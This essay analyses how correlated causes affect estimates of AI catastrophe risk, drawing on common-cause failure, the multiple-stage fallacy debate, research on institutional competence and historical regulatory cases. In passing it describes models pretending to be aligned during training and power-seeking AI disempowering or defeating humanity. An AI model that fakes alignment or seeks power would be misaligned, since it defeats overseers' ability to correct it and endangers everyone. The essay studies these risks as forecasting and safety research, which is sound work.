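Correlation also makes it more likely that everything fails, which matters most when any single success would be enough. If five safeguards each work half the time, the chance that all five fail is 3.1% when they are independent and about 9.6% with the shared cause from the main example. The chance is higher because an incompetent world will quite often fail at everything.

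Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which several redundant parts fail at once for the same reason. A nuclear plant may have two pumps where one would do, but a flood can disable both, and so can a maintenance crew that makes the same mistake on each. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Idaho National Laboratory use records of actual failures to estimate how common such failures are. Their main measure, the alpha factor, is the share of failure events that disable a given number of components together. For one category of motor-driven pumps installed in pairs, about 1.07% of failure events disable both.

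If each pump fails to start once in a thousand attempts and the failures are independent, both will fail together about once in a million attempts. An alpha factor of 1.07% implies about 21 shared failures per million. Most of the risk of both pumps failing together therefore comes from the 1% of failures that have a common cause, and making each pump a little more reliable in other respects would barely reduce it.

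The share also varies with the cause. For the same pumps, it is about 3.5% for environmental causes, such as heat or debris, and 1.9% for human error. Engineers can estimate these figures because they have decades of records, though Ma and colleagues warn that the data are becoming sparse. Reactors in the database had 32.8 common-cause events a year between 1997 and 2001, but only 3.3 a year between 2017 and 2020. There are no comparable records of civilizations trying to control advanced AI, so any figure for the strength of the common factor is a judgement.

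Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same idea to technical safeguards. Developers often describe their approach as defence in depth, which means using several protections so that one can fail without disaster. Ten independent protections that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the figure is 10%, and the other nine protections are useless. Even a weak correlation can greatly increase the chance of total failure. Suppose a shared cause disables all ten in 1% of cases and accounts for a tenth of each one's failures. The chance of total failure is then 1%, a hundred million times the independent figure.

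Dung and Mai compare seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might defeat them, to see how much the methods' weaknesses overlap. Three cheap methods share nearly all their weaknesses: training a model on people's ratings of its answers, training it on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. For example, all three could fail if judging an answer is not much easier than producing one, or if a model learns early on to pretend to be aligned. A better pair is debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge, and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty. In their analysis, these two have mostly different weaknesses, although either could fail if a model generalizes badly from its training.

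These are theoretical judgements about seven methods, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. Two methods can also share a weakness without always failing together. But one of the seven weaknesses, developers' unwillingness or inability to accept a "safety tax" (the extra cost or lost performance of a safer method), is not technical. Methods that avoid the weaknesses shared by the cheap ones tend to be expensive, and a company racing its rivals is unlikely to choose them. Dung and Mai suggest public funding and political action to address this. If they are right, the most independent backups depend on the institutions whose competence is in doubt.

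### What one success or failure tells you

When conditions share a cause, the result on one is evidence about the others. In the main example, success on a condition is about 2.7 times as likely in the competent world (0.9) as in the other one (about 0.33). Seeing one success raises the probability that the world is competent from 30% to 54%, and the chance of meeting the next condition from 50% to about 64%. Seeing one failure instead lowers these probabilities to 6% and about 36%.

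Each further success raises the probability of meeting the next condition, to 76% after two successes, 84% after three, and 88% after four. It can't go above 90%, because that is the probability of meeting each condition in a competent world.

How much anyone should learn from a result depends on what they expected. The pessimist who gives competence a 5% chance, and each condition 14%, would raise their probability for the next condition to about 36% after one success but lower it only to about 10% after one failure, because they already expected failure. They should therefore look hard for successes, which could change their mind, and shouldn't expect more failures to impress anyone who already agrees with them.

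If safe AI requires all five conditions, failing to meet any one of them is enough to make it unsafe. Forecasters who want to assess civilization's competence beforehand have to look at how it handles other problems, and that evidence is relevant only to the extent that AI safety depends on the same competence.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive. In a passage that Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) reprints, Silver explained that 2% is what you get from a 50% chance of surviving each one. (The exact figure is 1.6%.)

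After Trump had passed four of the stages, Yudkowsky used the forecast as his example of the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone makes an event look improbable by dividing it into stages and multiplying their probabilities. Silver's method implied that Trump had a 25% chance of surviving the last two stages, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Yudkowsky conceded that a low figure might have been reasonable at the start, but he objected to the reasoning that produced it.

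The two-state model shows how both can be true. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Trump was a much stronger candidate than he looked, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage, and that otherwise his chance at each stage was 46%. His overall chance of surviving any one stage, considered alone, is still 50%, and his chance of surviving all six is only 6%. But if he survives the first four, the probability that he is the strong candidate rises from 10% to 63%, and his chance of surviving the last two becomes 59%.

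Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes behind the fallacy. First, people multiply the probabilities they would give each stage today, when the probability of each later stage should assume that all the earlier ones have happened. Even those who know this find it hard to adjust their probabilities enough, because imagining a surprise has less effect than experiencing it. Second, people overlook routes to the same outcome that skip some of the stages. Third, they prefer moderate probabilities. Anyone who hesitates to go above 80% or 90% can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough stages, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more.

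In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith estimated the risk that AI systems would seek power and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He multiplied the probabilities of six premises. He gave a 65% chance that it becomes possible and affordable to build the relevant kind of AI, an 80% chance that there would then be strong incentives to build it, and a 40% chance that aligned versions would be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still looked attractive to deploy. With the other three premises, the result was about 5%, which he later revised to more than 10%. He warned that he might have treated the premises as less correlated than they are, and that catastrophe could happen even if some of them were false. He also tried a version with only three premises, but pointed out that using very few can hide how many things an argument requires.

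Soares wasn't satisfied, and observed in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that a person trying to look reasonably uncertain will put each of *n* premises near 50%, which drives the answer towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.5% for six premises and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. When Soares tested himself, his rough numbers gave a 77% chance of catastrophe with three premises and 69% with six, and he took the difference as a sign that he hadn't fully escaped the fallacy either.

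Carlsmith's figure falls between those two, but this proves little, since an honest estimate could have landed there too. The difference between Soares's own answers is better evidence, because he was estimating nearly the same thing each time and still gave the lower number for the longer list.

### The same mistake in reverse

A disjunctive argument, in which any one of several things would be enough for the conclusion, can go wrong in the opposite direction. Several moderate probabilities can combine to make the conclusion look almost certain. Suppose someone lists ten ways AI could cause a catastrophe, gives each a 20% chance and treats them as independent. The chance of at least one is then 89%. If the true figure for each is 5%, the chance of at least one is 40%. If all ten come from one underlying cause and always occur together, the chance of at least one is no more than the chance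 of that cause.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, gives an example of a weak argument for his own side's conclusion. Someone could assign each of the next hundred years a 1% chance of superintelligence killing everyone, because that feels about right, and conclude that the risk over the century is 63%. Nothing about the year 2093, for example, justifies the 1%, which just seems modest for a year nobody knows much about.

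Carlsmith had also restated his argument in positive terms, as a case that humanity would be fine, hoping to counter the effect of a question's wording on people's answers. Soares objected that this version was disjunctive, since survival needs only one of the premises about catastrophe to be false. Assigning a cautious 50% to each of six premises makes the chance of catastrophe 1 in 64 and the chance of survival 63 in 64. He thought the proper comparison was a conjunctive case for survival. For example, humanity might need at least twenty years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), and the chance of getting all three is 22.5%.

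Carlsmith answered that humanity might well survive even if one or more of the three were missing. For example, a research community that isn't very competent could still solve an easy problem. This is a strong reply, because the 22.5% figure depends on the assumption that everyone dies if any of the three is missing. The same reply applies to Soares's list of sixteen requirements. If all sixteen are necessary and independent, the chance of survival is 19% when each has a 90% chance of being met and 85% when each has a 99% chance. Hardly anyone can tell by intuition whether a requirement on such a list deserves 90% or 99%.

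Forecasters can still multiply probabilities. Carlsmith's example is a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. This requires several unlikely things, so the right estimate is tiny. The chain rule is always valid, and the fallacy comes from how people choose the stages and their probabilities.

### Counting the correlation twice

A forecaster who applies the chain rule with properly conditional probabilities has already allowed for the correlation. In the main example, the chances of meeting each condition after succeeding at all the earlier ones are 50%, 64%, 76%, 84% and 88%. Their product is 18%, the same result as the two-state formula gives. Raising the 18% because "these things are correlated" would count the correlation twice. The shared cause already makes joint success about 5.75 times as likely as it would be if the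 conditions were independent, and multiplying by 5.75 again would give a probability of 103%.

Jeff Kaufman made this defence when Yudkowsky called his estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) an egregious case of the fallacy. He said that all his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps, and that he had left out alternative routes because one route seemed much more likely than the rest. He wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had been useful, before anyone called it a fallacy.

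A reader of the post thought Kaufman had probably still not adjusted his later numbers enough. Kaufman's estimates gave only about a 3% chance that a person would get frozen and stay frozen without mishap. If that did happen, it would probably be for a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, which would also make it more likely that someone develops the technology for revival. Making this kind of adjustment across about thirty steps would be very hard, however sincerely Kaufman tried.

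The same argument came up over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog estimated in a review that the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control from misaligned AI is 2.6%. He gave a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training fails to align them, 30% that better alignment methods also fail, 40% that nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss, and 80% that the systems can defeat humanity. He knew about the fallacy and said he had estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier stages had gone badly.

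Harms replied that saying so doesn't show that someone has avoided the mistake. He also thought the blogger had left out other routes to disaster, such as people gradually losing control as AI systems outcompete them. His point about conditioning is fair as a warning. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than the blogger hoped, so better methods are more likely to fail too. Raising their chance of failure from 30% to 60%, and the chance that no one shuts the systems down from 40% to 60%, would increase the total from 2.6% to 7.8%. But if the blogger had already accounted for this, his 30% and 40% were correct, and raising them would be double counting. We can't tell how much a particular person underadjusted just from knowing that people tend to condition too little.

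One check is to ask a forecaster for two probabilities for each condition, one as of today and one assuming every earlier condition has been met. In the main example, the fifth condition has a 50% chance today and an 88% chance after four successes. A forecaster who gives 50% both times is treating the conditions as independent, even if they say they have conditioned on the earlier successes, and should be able to explain why.

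Carlsmith prefers to make the common factor an explicit premise with its own probability. If Trump's chances depended on whether he was really a very effective campaigner, he says, then that should be one of the premises. The two-state model includes such a premise for competence, so forecasters don't have to imagine four successes in a row to estimate the chance of a fifth. They must still decide which conditions competence affects. In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith names "general civilizational incompetence" as one possible shared cause, but he thinks the ease of alignment has little to do with how well civilization responds.

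The answer depends heavily on which conditions are assumed to share a cause. If four of the five conditions in the main example depend on competence and the fifth is independent of it, the chance that all five are met falls from 18% to about 10%. If three depend on one kind of competence and two on another, unrelated kind, it falls to about 8%.

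## Whether institutional competence is one general ability or many

Psychologists have asked a similar question about individuals. In 1904 Charles Spearman showed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on most others, even if the tests have little in common. Researchers have since applied his approach to small groups and whole countries, and found signs of a general ability in both. Those who compare agencies within a single government find much weaker signs of one.

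### What a general factor is

The main tool is factor analysis. Suppose 40 groups of people each attempt five tasks. A researcher rescales the scores so that each task has the same variance (a measure of spread), then calculates the correlation between every pair of tasks. If most of these correlations are positive, some weighted average of the five scores will account for a good part of the total variance. The weighted average that accounts for the most is the first factor. The second accounts for as much as possible of what is left, and so on. If the first accounts for far more than the others, researchers call it a general factor.

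Its share of the variance depends on how strongly the tasks are correlated. In the simplest case, where every pair of *k* tasks has the same positive correlation *r*, the share is

(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

When five tasks are unrelated, the strongest single factor explains 20% of the variation in scores, because no factor explains more than any other. When each pair of tasks has a correlation of 0.28, it explains 42%, which is less impressive than it sounds because the baseline is 20%. If scores follow a bell curve, a group that is above average on one of these correlated tasks has only a 59% chance of being above average on another.

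### An experiment with small groups

The 0.28 comes from *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), in which Woolley, Chabris and colleagues randomly assigned 699 people to groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and planning a shopping trip. The correlations between tasks ranged from 0.12 (brainstorming and moral reasoning) to 0.50 (visual puzzles and typing). The first factor explained 43% of the variance, compared with the usual 30–50% for individual intelligence tests, and the second explained 18%.

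The factor also predicted how well groups did at a new task. At the end of the session, each group played checkers against a computer, and its result had a correlation of 0.52 with its score on the factor. The correlation with its members' average intelligence was 0.18, too weak to distinguish from chance. A second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, gave similar results using an architectural design problem as the final task. When 63 people worked on that problem alone, their intelligence did predict their performance.

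Groups scored higher on the factor if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and lower if a few people did most of the talking. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction made no clear difference. This fits Yudkowsky's view that a system full of able people can still work badly. But the groups were strangers cooperating for an afternoon, without voters, budgets or commercial rivals, so the experiment is better evidence that a collective ability can exist than that governments have one.

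### Capable states

For governments, the closest equivalent is research on state capacity, which is roughly a state's ability to carry out its policies. Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, expected state capacity to have three parts: raising revenue, using force to keep order, and administration. They gathered 21 indicators for 1960 to 2015, covering up to 163 countries in a given year, and fitted statistical models with one, two and three dimensions. Only the one-dimensional model consistently produced stable estimates.

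That doesn't rule out the other dimensions, since patchy data can also keep a complicated model from converging. But most of the indicators do rise and fall together. The overall score correlates at 0.83 with the quality of a country's statistics, 0.77 with law and order, and 0.66 with tax revenue as a share of the economy. The exceptions are soldiers per head (0.26) and police officers per head (0.03). Hanson and Sigman suggest that weak rulers may hire more security forces because they are weak, so the size of those forces is a poor measure of control.

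General capacity also predicts later results. Countries that scored one point higher in 1960 (about one standard deviation) had around 12 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births in 2010. They also had more hospital beds and better access to water. These differences remain after controlling for income in 1960, democracy and tax revenue.

The World Bank's governance ratings show a similar pattern. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2025) describes six ratings, which combine 35 sources and cover over 200 economies. They include the rule of law, control of corruption, and "voice and accountability", which is roughly how democratic a country is. Langbein and Knack (2010) analysed the six ratings and concluded that they seem to measure one broad concept.

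Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2010), who created the ratings, replied that the six ratings are strongly correlated but that the correlation doesn't show why. People with degrees earn more, for example, but that could be because university teaches useful skills or because clever people tend both to get degrees and to earn more. The same correlation between the ratings would appear if weak democracy encouraged corruption, if corruption undermined democracy, or if something like "good government" drove both.

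Hanson and Sigman explain their single dimension largely by mutual support: taxes pay for soldiers and clerks, who in turn make taxes easier to collect. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use such data to support a common factor in AI safety. Whether the explanation is mutual support or general competence also matters in practice. A better AI regulator might improve alignment research if the success conditions help each other, but it won't by itself do so if general competence drives them all.

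The correlations may also come from the people doing the rating. An expert who knows that a country is rich and orderly may give high marks to its courts, tax office and civil service without looking closely at any of them. Eight of Hanson and Sigman's 21 indicators come from three sets of expert ratings. They note that one of these, on the quality of bureaucracies, may partly reflect how well a country's economy or society is doing.

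Raters' impressions can't explain everything, though. Hanson and Sigman also used an experiment in which economists sent ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries and waited for the post office to return them. About 60% came back. A country with one more point of capacity returned 21 percentage points more of its letters, and returned them 69 days sooner on average, after allowing for income. These figures don't depend on anyone's opinion, so although the ratings probably exaggerate how general state capacity is, they do reflect real differences between countries.

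State capacity is narrower than civilizational adequacy. Hanson and Sigman leave out whether a state chooses good goals, to separate being unable to do something from deciding not to. They cite the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who describes the American state as limited in what it takes on but very strong within those limits. A state that is good at carrying out policies could be very effective at either enforcing a halt to dangerous AI projects or running one itself.

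### Good and bad agencies in the same government

National scores also hide large differences within countries. Gingerich (2013), in *Governance Indicators and the Level of Analysis Problem*, surveyed public employees in Bolivia, Brazil and Chile. He found that capacity often varies more between agencies within a country than between the countries' public sectors as a whole. A country's reputation was a poor guide to how its agencies compared with agencies doing the same job elsewhere.

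Brazil is the best-studied case, and scholars have written for decades about its "islands of excellence", capable agencies in a state where patronage is widespread. Bersch, Praça and Taylor (2017), in *State Capacity, Bureaucratic Politicization, and Corruption in the Brazilian State*, used records on more than 326,000 civil servants to measure federal agencies' capacity, their autonomy from political parties, and how far a single party dominated each agency's staff. They based the capacity measure on facts such as salaries, length of service and the share of staff in expert careers, so it doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. Taylor's slides on the 95 most important agencies, *State Capacity, Politicization, and Why it Matters in Brazil*, report only low correlations between the three measures. An agency can therefore have skilled, well-paid staff and still be full of party loyalists.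 Low capacity and low autonomy were each associated with more newspaper stories about corruption.

Differences like these also affect what reforms will work. CDDRL's *Two Faces of Autonomy*, a research summary from Stanford, describes a study by Bersch and Fukuyama that used a 2018 survey of over 3,200 Brazilian officials. Those who thought their agency was more independent of politicians also tended to rate its work more highly. Both too many and too few rules were associated with lower-rated work. How much either factor mattered depended on the agency's capacity, and less independence may help a weak agency, for instance if politicians appoint qualified experts to it. The rater problem applies here too, because the same officials judged both their agency's freedom and its quality. The summary's warning against applying one remedy to every agency is still sensible.

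Institutional competence can have a general factor across countries even if agencies within each country differ widely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that countries' general levels of competence have a standard deviation of 10 points, and that agencies within each country have a standard deviation of 20 around that level. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so knowing the country explains 100 out of 500, or a fifth, of the variance between agencies. If you average 20 agencies per country, the variance due to individual agencies falls from 400 to 20, and national differences explain 100 out of 120, or 83%, of the variance between the averages. An index built from these averages would therefore measure countries well but predict the competence of any single agency poorly.

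AI policy may depend on a few offices, such as a safety institute or an export-control bureau. How well the rest of the government works is some evidence of how well these offices work, but their own staff, budget and independence are probably much stronger evidence.

### Competent at the harder task

In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022), Soares returned to his argument that governments wasted the warning of COVID-19 and would waste one about AI too. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied with the only viable counterargument he had heard, that a government can be competent at X and incompetent at Y, even if X is objectively harder, because it is "big and diverse and crazy". He suggested that this might leave a 10% hope of getting the government to behave sanely about AGI. He would find the argument more convincing if people could name cases where governments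 had handled something harder than COVID-19, and he wondered whether the Y2K computer bug and the ban on biological weapons qualified.

The Brazilian evidence supports his premise. So does the arithmetic of general factors, since it implies that even the groups in Woolley and colleagues' experiment would often do better at one task than another. Another commenter, Mau, gave the example that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons was probably harder than it would be to ban gain-of-function research, which can make germs more dangerous. LawrenceC agreed, but pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb and could put pressure on them. Kaj Sotala recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's conclusion that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them.

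These replies suggest that a task can be "harder" either because it takes more skill and organization or because powerful people don't want it done. Governments may manage tasks that demand great skill while failing at simple ones that powerful people oppose. Restraint in AI is hard in the second way because, as LawrenceC noted, the research is extremely profitable. So a government's success at a difficult task is encouraging for restraint only if someone powerful stood to lose from it.

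Kokotajlo's argument also weakens some grounds for optimism. If competence at one task is poor evidence of competence at another, the failures over COVID-19 are weaker evidence about AI, but a success with AI regulation would also be weaker evidence that restraint or alignment will go well. If safety needs many separate conditions, a common factor would also do much less to raise the chance that all of them are met. LawrenceC took a middle position, that governments have a "general factor of sanity" but also vary tremendously from task to task, which is close to what the data on states and agencies suggest.

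### Three kinds of correlation

The argument about AI depends on whether alignment is more likely to succeed in the possible futures of our world where governance succeeds. Even perfect data on governments would not fully answer this, because they would show other kinds of correlation. They could show how performance on different tasks correlates across countries, where states that collect taxes well also tend to deliver letters well. They could also show how consistent performance is across tasks within one country, where a good central bank may or may not come with a good health ministry.

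Success at different tasks can be correlated across countries without being correlated across the possible futures of one country. Suppose half of all countries succeed at any given task 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, and that successes are otherwise independent. Across all countries, success at one task has a correlation of about 0.38 with success at another. But if you already know which kind of country you live in, its success at one task gives you no further evidence about whether it will succeed at another.

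Conversely, different abilities can be correlated across possible futures without being correlated across countries. If every government were equally competent, peacetime data would show no correlation between these abilities across countries. But a war between great powers might still wreck both arms-control talks and international research, so the two would fail together in some futures and not in others.

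Agencies can have different chances of success that still rise and fall together. A country's tax office might always be better than its environment ministry, for example, but a new president could improve both.

Correlation across futures comes from something still unsettled that affects several conditions. This could be an event that hasn't happened, such as a war or an election, or our ignorance of how competent our institutions are. In the two-state model, the correlation comes from that ignorance, so someone who was certain about competence would need a different reason to expect correlation.

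Historical data could partly bridge the gap. Evidence that many agencies usually improved and declined together over decades would support the argument much better than a snapshot. Hanson and Sigman have yearly scores, but most countries that scored high in 1975 still did in 2015, so there isn't much change to learn from. Some of the largest falls were in Somalia, Libya, Syria and Iraq. State collapse probably ruins most institutions at once, but it is a poor model for a rich country that regulates AI badly.

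It would also help to compare only countries that resemble those building advanced AI. The worldwide correlations are high in large part because they include countries as different as Singapore and Somalia. Hanson and Sigman's capacity score correlates at 0.80 with the impartiality of public administration. Among countries whose capacity varied only a third as much, with the same scatter around the trend, that correlation would be about 0.41. General capacity may separate working states from failed ones very well but be much less useful for predicting which working states will handle a new technology well.

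### What alignment, governance and restraint share

The remaining way to bridge the gap is to look for causes that the success conditions share. Michael Townsend, another commenter on Soares's post, suggested something like this for governments, whose competence in a given field he thought might be fairly arbitrary. He thought it would be better to study what makes them more or less competent. For AI, the obvious candidates are attention, honest information, expertise, trust and coordination, and the three conditions require them in different forms.

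| | Alignment | Governance | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Developers fund the work before a disaster | Legislators find time for it | Leaders are worried enough to give up profits |
| Honest information | Researchers find out which methods fail | Regulators know what companies have built | Rivals can check that each has stopped |
| Expertise | Machine-learning research | Law, inspection and enforcement | Judging which step would be unsafe |
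| Trust | Managers believe their safety staff | Companies share test results with officials | Rivals believe each other's promises |
| Coordination | One team can publish a method for all | Agencies and countries apply similar rules | Nearly every leading developer has to join |

Honest information is the best candidate for a common factor, because all three conditions rely on much of the same information, and AI developers hold most of it. A company that hides failed safety tests misleads outside researchers, regulators and rivals at once. Expertise is a much weaker candidate. A country could have excellent machine-learning researchers but no official who can draft a workable rule, and training more researchers wouldn't fix that.

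Alignment depends less on coordination than governance and restraint do. A single good team might find a method that everyone else can copy, even while governments are quarrelling. Others would still have to adopt it, but that is easier if the method is cheap. Restraint, however, can fail if one large developer refuses to stop. I therefore expect governance and restraint to be more strongly correlated with each other than either is with alignment.

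LawrenceC was hopeful partly because the American government seemed to take AI more seriously than COVID-19, as a matter of national security and competition with China. Quanticle, another commenter, doubted that this helped, since a government worried about losing to China may accept the danger to stay ahead. In that case, more government attention could bring more research funding, and perhaps tighter control of AI companies, while making it less likely that anyone stops development.

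## Competence before and after a disaster

Governments that did little to prevent a disaster sometimes handle it well once it has begun, so how competent they seem may depend on when they have to act. Anticipatory competence is the ability to act on a risk before it has done serious harm. It requires forecasts good enough to identify the danger, and people willing to pay for protection they may never need. Reactive competence is the ability to respond well once harm has occurred, which requires someone to notice the harm, trace its cause, act quickly and change the rules to prevent a recurrence.

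Voters rarely reward governments for preventing disasters. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion to remove a 3% chance of losing $100 billion. This saves $3 billion on average, but 97 times out of 100 the loss would never have happened, and voters notice only the spending. After a disaster, far fewer people need to be persuaded that the danger is real. Carlsmith's capability restraint mostly has to come before a disaster, since a developer has to stop before the step that would take it outside its safety range.

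### Collingridge's dilemma

People who act early also have less information. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this the "dilemma of control". When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are clear, businesses and habits depend on it, and controlling it is slow and expensive. He recommended relying less on prediction and preferring technologies that are easy to correct later.

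Later experience suggests that the dilemma is real but often manageable. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, points out that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new engine, for example, may emit well-known pollutants. Regulators eventually controlled pollution from cars, though only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. The failures of nuclear reactors and airliners are harder to predict, so engineers built in several layers of protection. Biologists paused some early genetic experiments while they assessed the risks.

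The article puts AI in a more difficult group of technologies, those defined so loosely that a rule may easily cover too much or too little. It also warns that catching up counts as success only if the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible.

### Two drug disasters

American drug law shows how well reacting to a disaster can work. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an effective treatment for throat infections, as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, and the law didn't require toxicity tests. The company sent out 633 shipments, and more than 100 people in 15 states died.

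Doctors in Tulsa reported deaths to the American Medical Association on 11 October. The association's laboratory identified the poison, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then sent nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the rest. They recovered over 234 of the 240 gallons. At the same rate of deaths per gallon, the whole batch would have killed more than 4,000 people. The FDA had the legal power to seize the drug only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol, instead of a "solution".

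According to *Part II* of the FDA's official history, a bill to replace the old law had already been before Congress for five years. President Roosevelt signed it in June 1938, about eight months after the first reports. Companies now had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

That requirement helped the United States avoid most of the next disaster. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that Canada and 20 other countries had allowed, because she found the company's safety data incomplete. Reports that it caused severe birth defects appeared in 1961. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the number of birth defects worldwide at over 10,000, and notes that about 20,000 American patients had taken the drug in a trial. As Clarke recounts in *50 Years Ago*, few people had listened when Senator Estes Kefauver called for stricter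 rules two years earlier, but Congress passed them in 1962. Companies then had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and could no longer start selling it just because the FDA hadn't objected within 60 days.

Both laws were reactions to disasters, and patients were harmed because of the delay. But Kelsey acted in anticipation of harm, and she didn't have to predict birth defects to do so. The 1938 law let her refuse a drug until the company had shown it was safe. This partly avoids Collingridge's dilemma, because a regulator can act without knowing what the harm will be.

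Reacting after the disaster was enough in 1937 because the harm was visible (patients died within weeks), limited (a few gallons killed about 100 people) and attributable (a laboratory could identify the poison). Society could survive the failure and use what it learned to prevent another. There was also time to find most of the bottles before anyone drank from them.

### Acting before the harm

The best-known success at acting early is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), CFC manufacturers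 responded with full-page advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents. Even so, American consumers gave up CFC sprays, and regulators banned nonessential ones in 1978, before anyone had measured the predicted damage.

The Montreal Protocol was only partly preventive, because governments acted after a frightening sign, though before they had proof and before most of the harm to people's health. Antarctic research stations recorded a fall in ozone of about 20% in 1981, but none of them published the results that year. British scientists raised the alarm about the "ozone hole" in May 1985, and 24 countries and the European Commission signed the treaty in September 1987. Benedick, the chief American negotiator, points out that computer models still gave contradictory predictions, and that scientists proved CFCs were responsible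 for the hole only in March 1988. Governments later extended the controls from 8 substances to over 90.

They did much of the early work without public pressure. Dialogue Earth reports that newspapers in several major countries carried very few stories about ozone between 1977 and 1985. The treaty appears to be working. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives expected recovery dates of about 2066 over the Antarctic and 2040 for most of the world. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, but NOAA (2026) attributes this to the weather and still considers the long-term recovery on track.

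Companies that made or used CFCs had to pay for new chemicals and equipment, but some also gained. The Rapid Transition Alliance notes that DuPont, which made a quarter of the world's CFCs, first resisted controls and then backed the treaty, partly because it could sell substitutes. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein (2011) attributes American support to a calculation of costs and benefits for the United States alone. From 1990, an international fund paid developing countries' extra costs. AI companies have less reason to accept restraint, unless they can sell a safer system in place of the one they give up.

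The Y2K repairs are a clearer example of acting before a disaster. Many computer programs stored years as two digits and might have treated 2000 as 1900. Programmers had warned about this for decades, but organizations did most of the repairs in the late 1990s. The US Commerce Department estimated that the repairs cost the United States about $100 billion. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, but countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures, so some of the spending was probably unnecessary. The organizations that owned the computers paid most of the cost, and they would also have suffered if their systems had failed. They knew when the problem would occur, what caused it and how to fix it, whereas AI developers don't know any of these things about a future loss of control.

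Asteroid surveys also began before any disaster, since no asteroid is known to have destroyed a city. In 1998, four years after a comet hit Jupiter, NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years. It reached this goal a few years late. Congress also told it to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but by then NASA had found fewer than half. The argument for hope that Muehlhauser set out in 2013 used asteroids as an example of elites responding to a visible danger. Elites did respond, but the search cost taxpayers only about $4 million a year for much of the 2000s, and no industry had to give anything up.

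### MIRI's search for a good comparison

Also in 2013, Muehlhauser asked Jonah Sinick to study how policy-makers had handled problems more like AGI. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* presents their first findings and lists six features of AGI that a useful historical case should largely share:

1. It may become a major threat at a somewhat unpredictable time.
2. The world may have very little experience with it when it does.
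3. A good outcome may require countries to solve a difficult coordination problem.
4. Adequate preparation may require a lot of careful work in advance.
5. Policy-makers have strong personal incentives to solve the problem.
6. Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

The 2008 financial crisis seemed the most informative of the cases they examined in any detail. Sinick relied on a book by Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. The crisis cost Americans an estimated $13 trillion and hurt most businesses and workers, including many powerful people, who still failed to see it coming and prevent it. Senior officials ignored Brooksley Born, a regulator who had warned about excessive borrowing, and no agency was responsible for some of the risks. Some of the financiers involved still received large bonuses. Sinick called the record a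 "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will deal successfully with AI.

The comparison is imperfect, as MIRI acknowledges. Financial crises had happened before, preventing this one was mostly a national problem, and hardly anyone involved was in danger of dying. Officials also moved much faster once banks began to fail. In October 2008 Congress authorized $700 billion to stabilize the financial system, and in 2010 it passed stricter rules. These measures came too late to prevent a deep recession, but an economy can recover from one.

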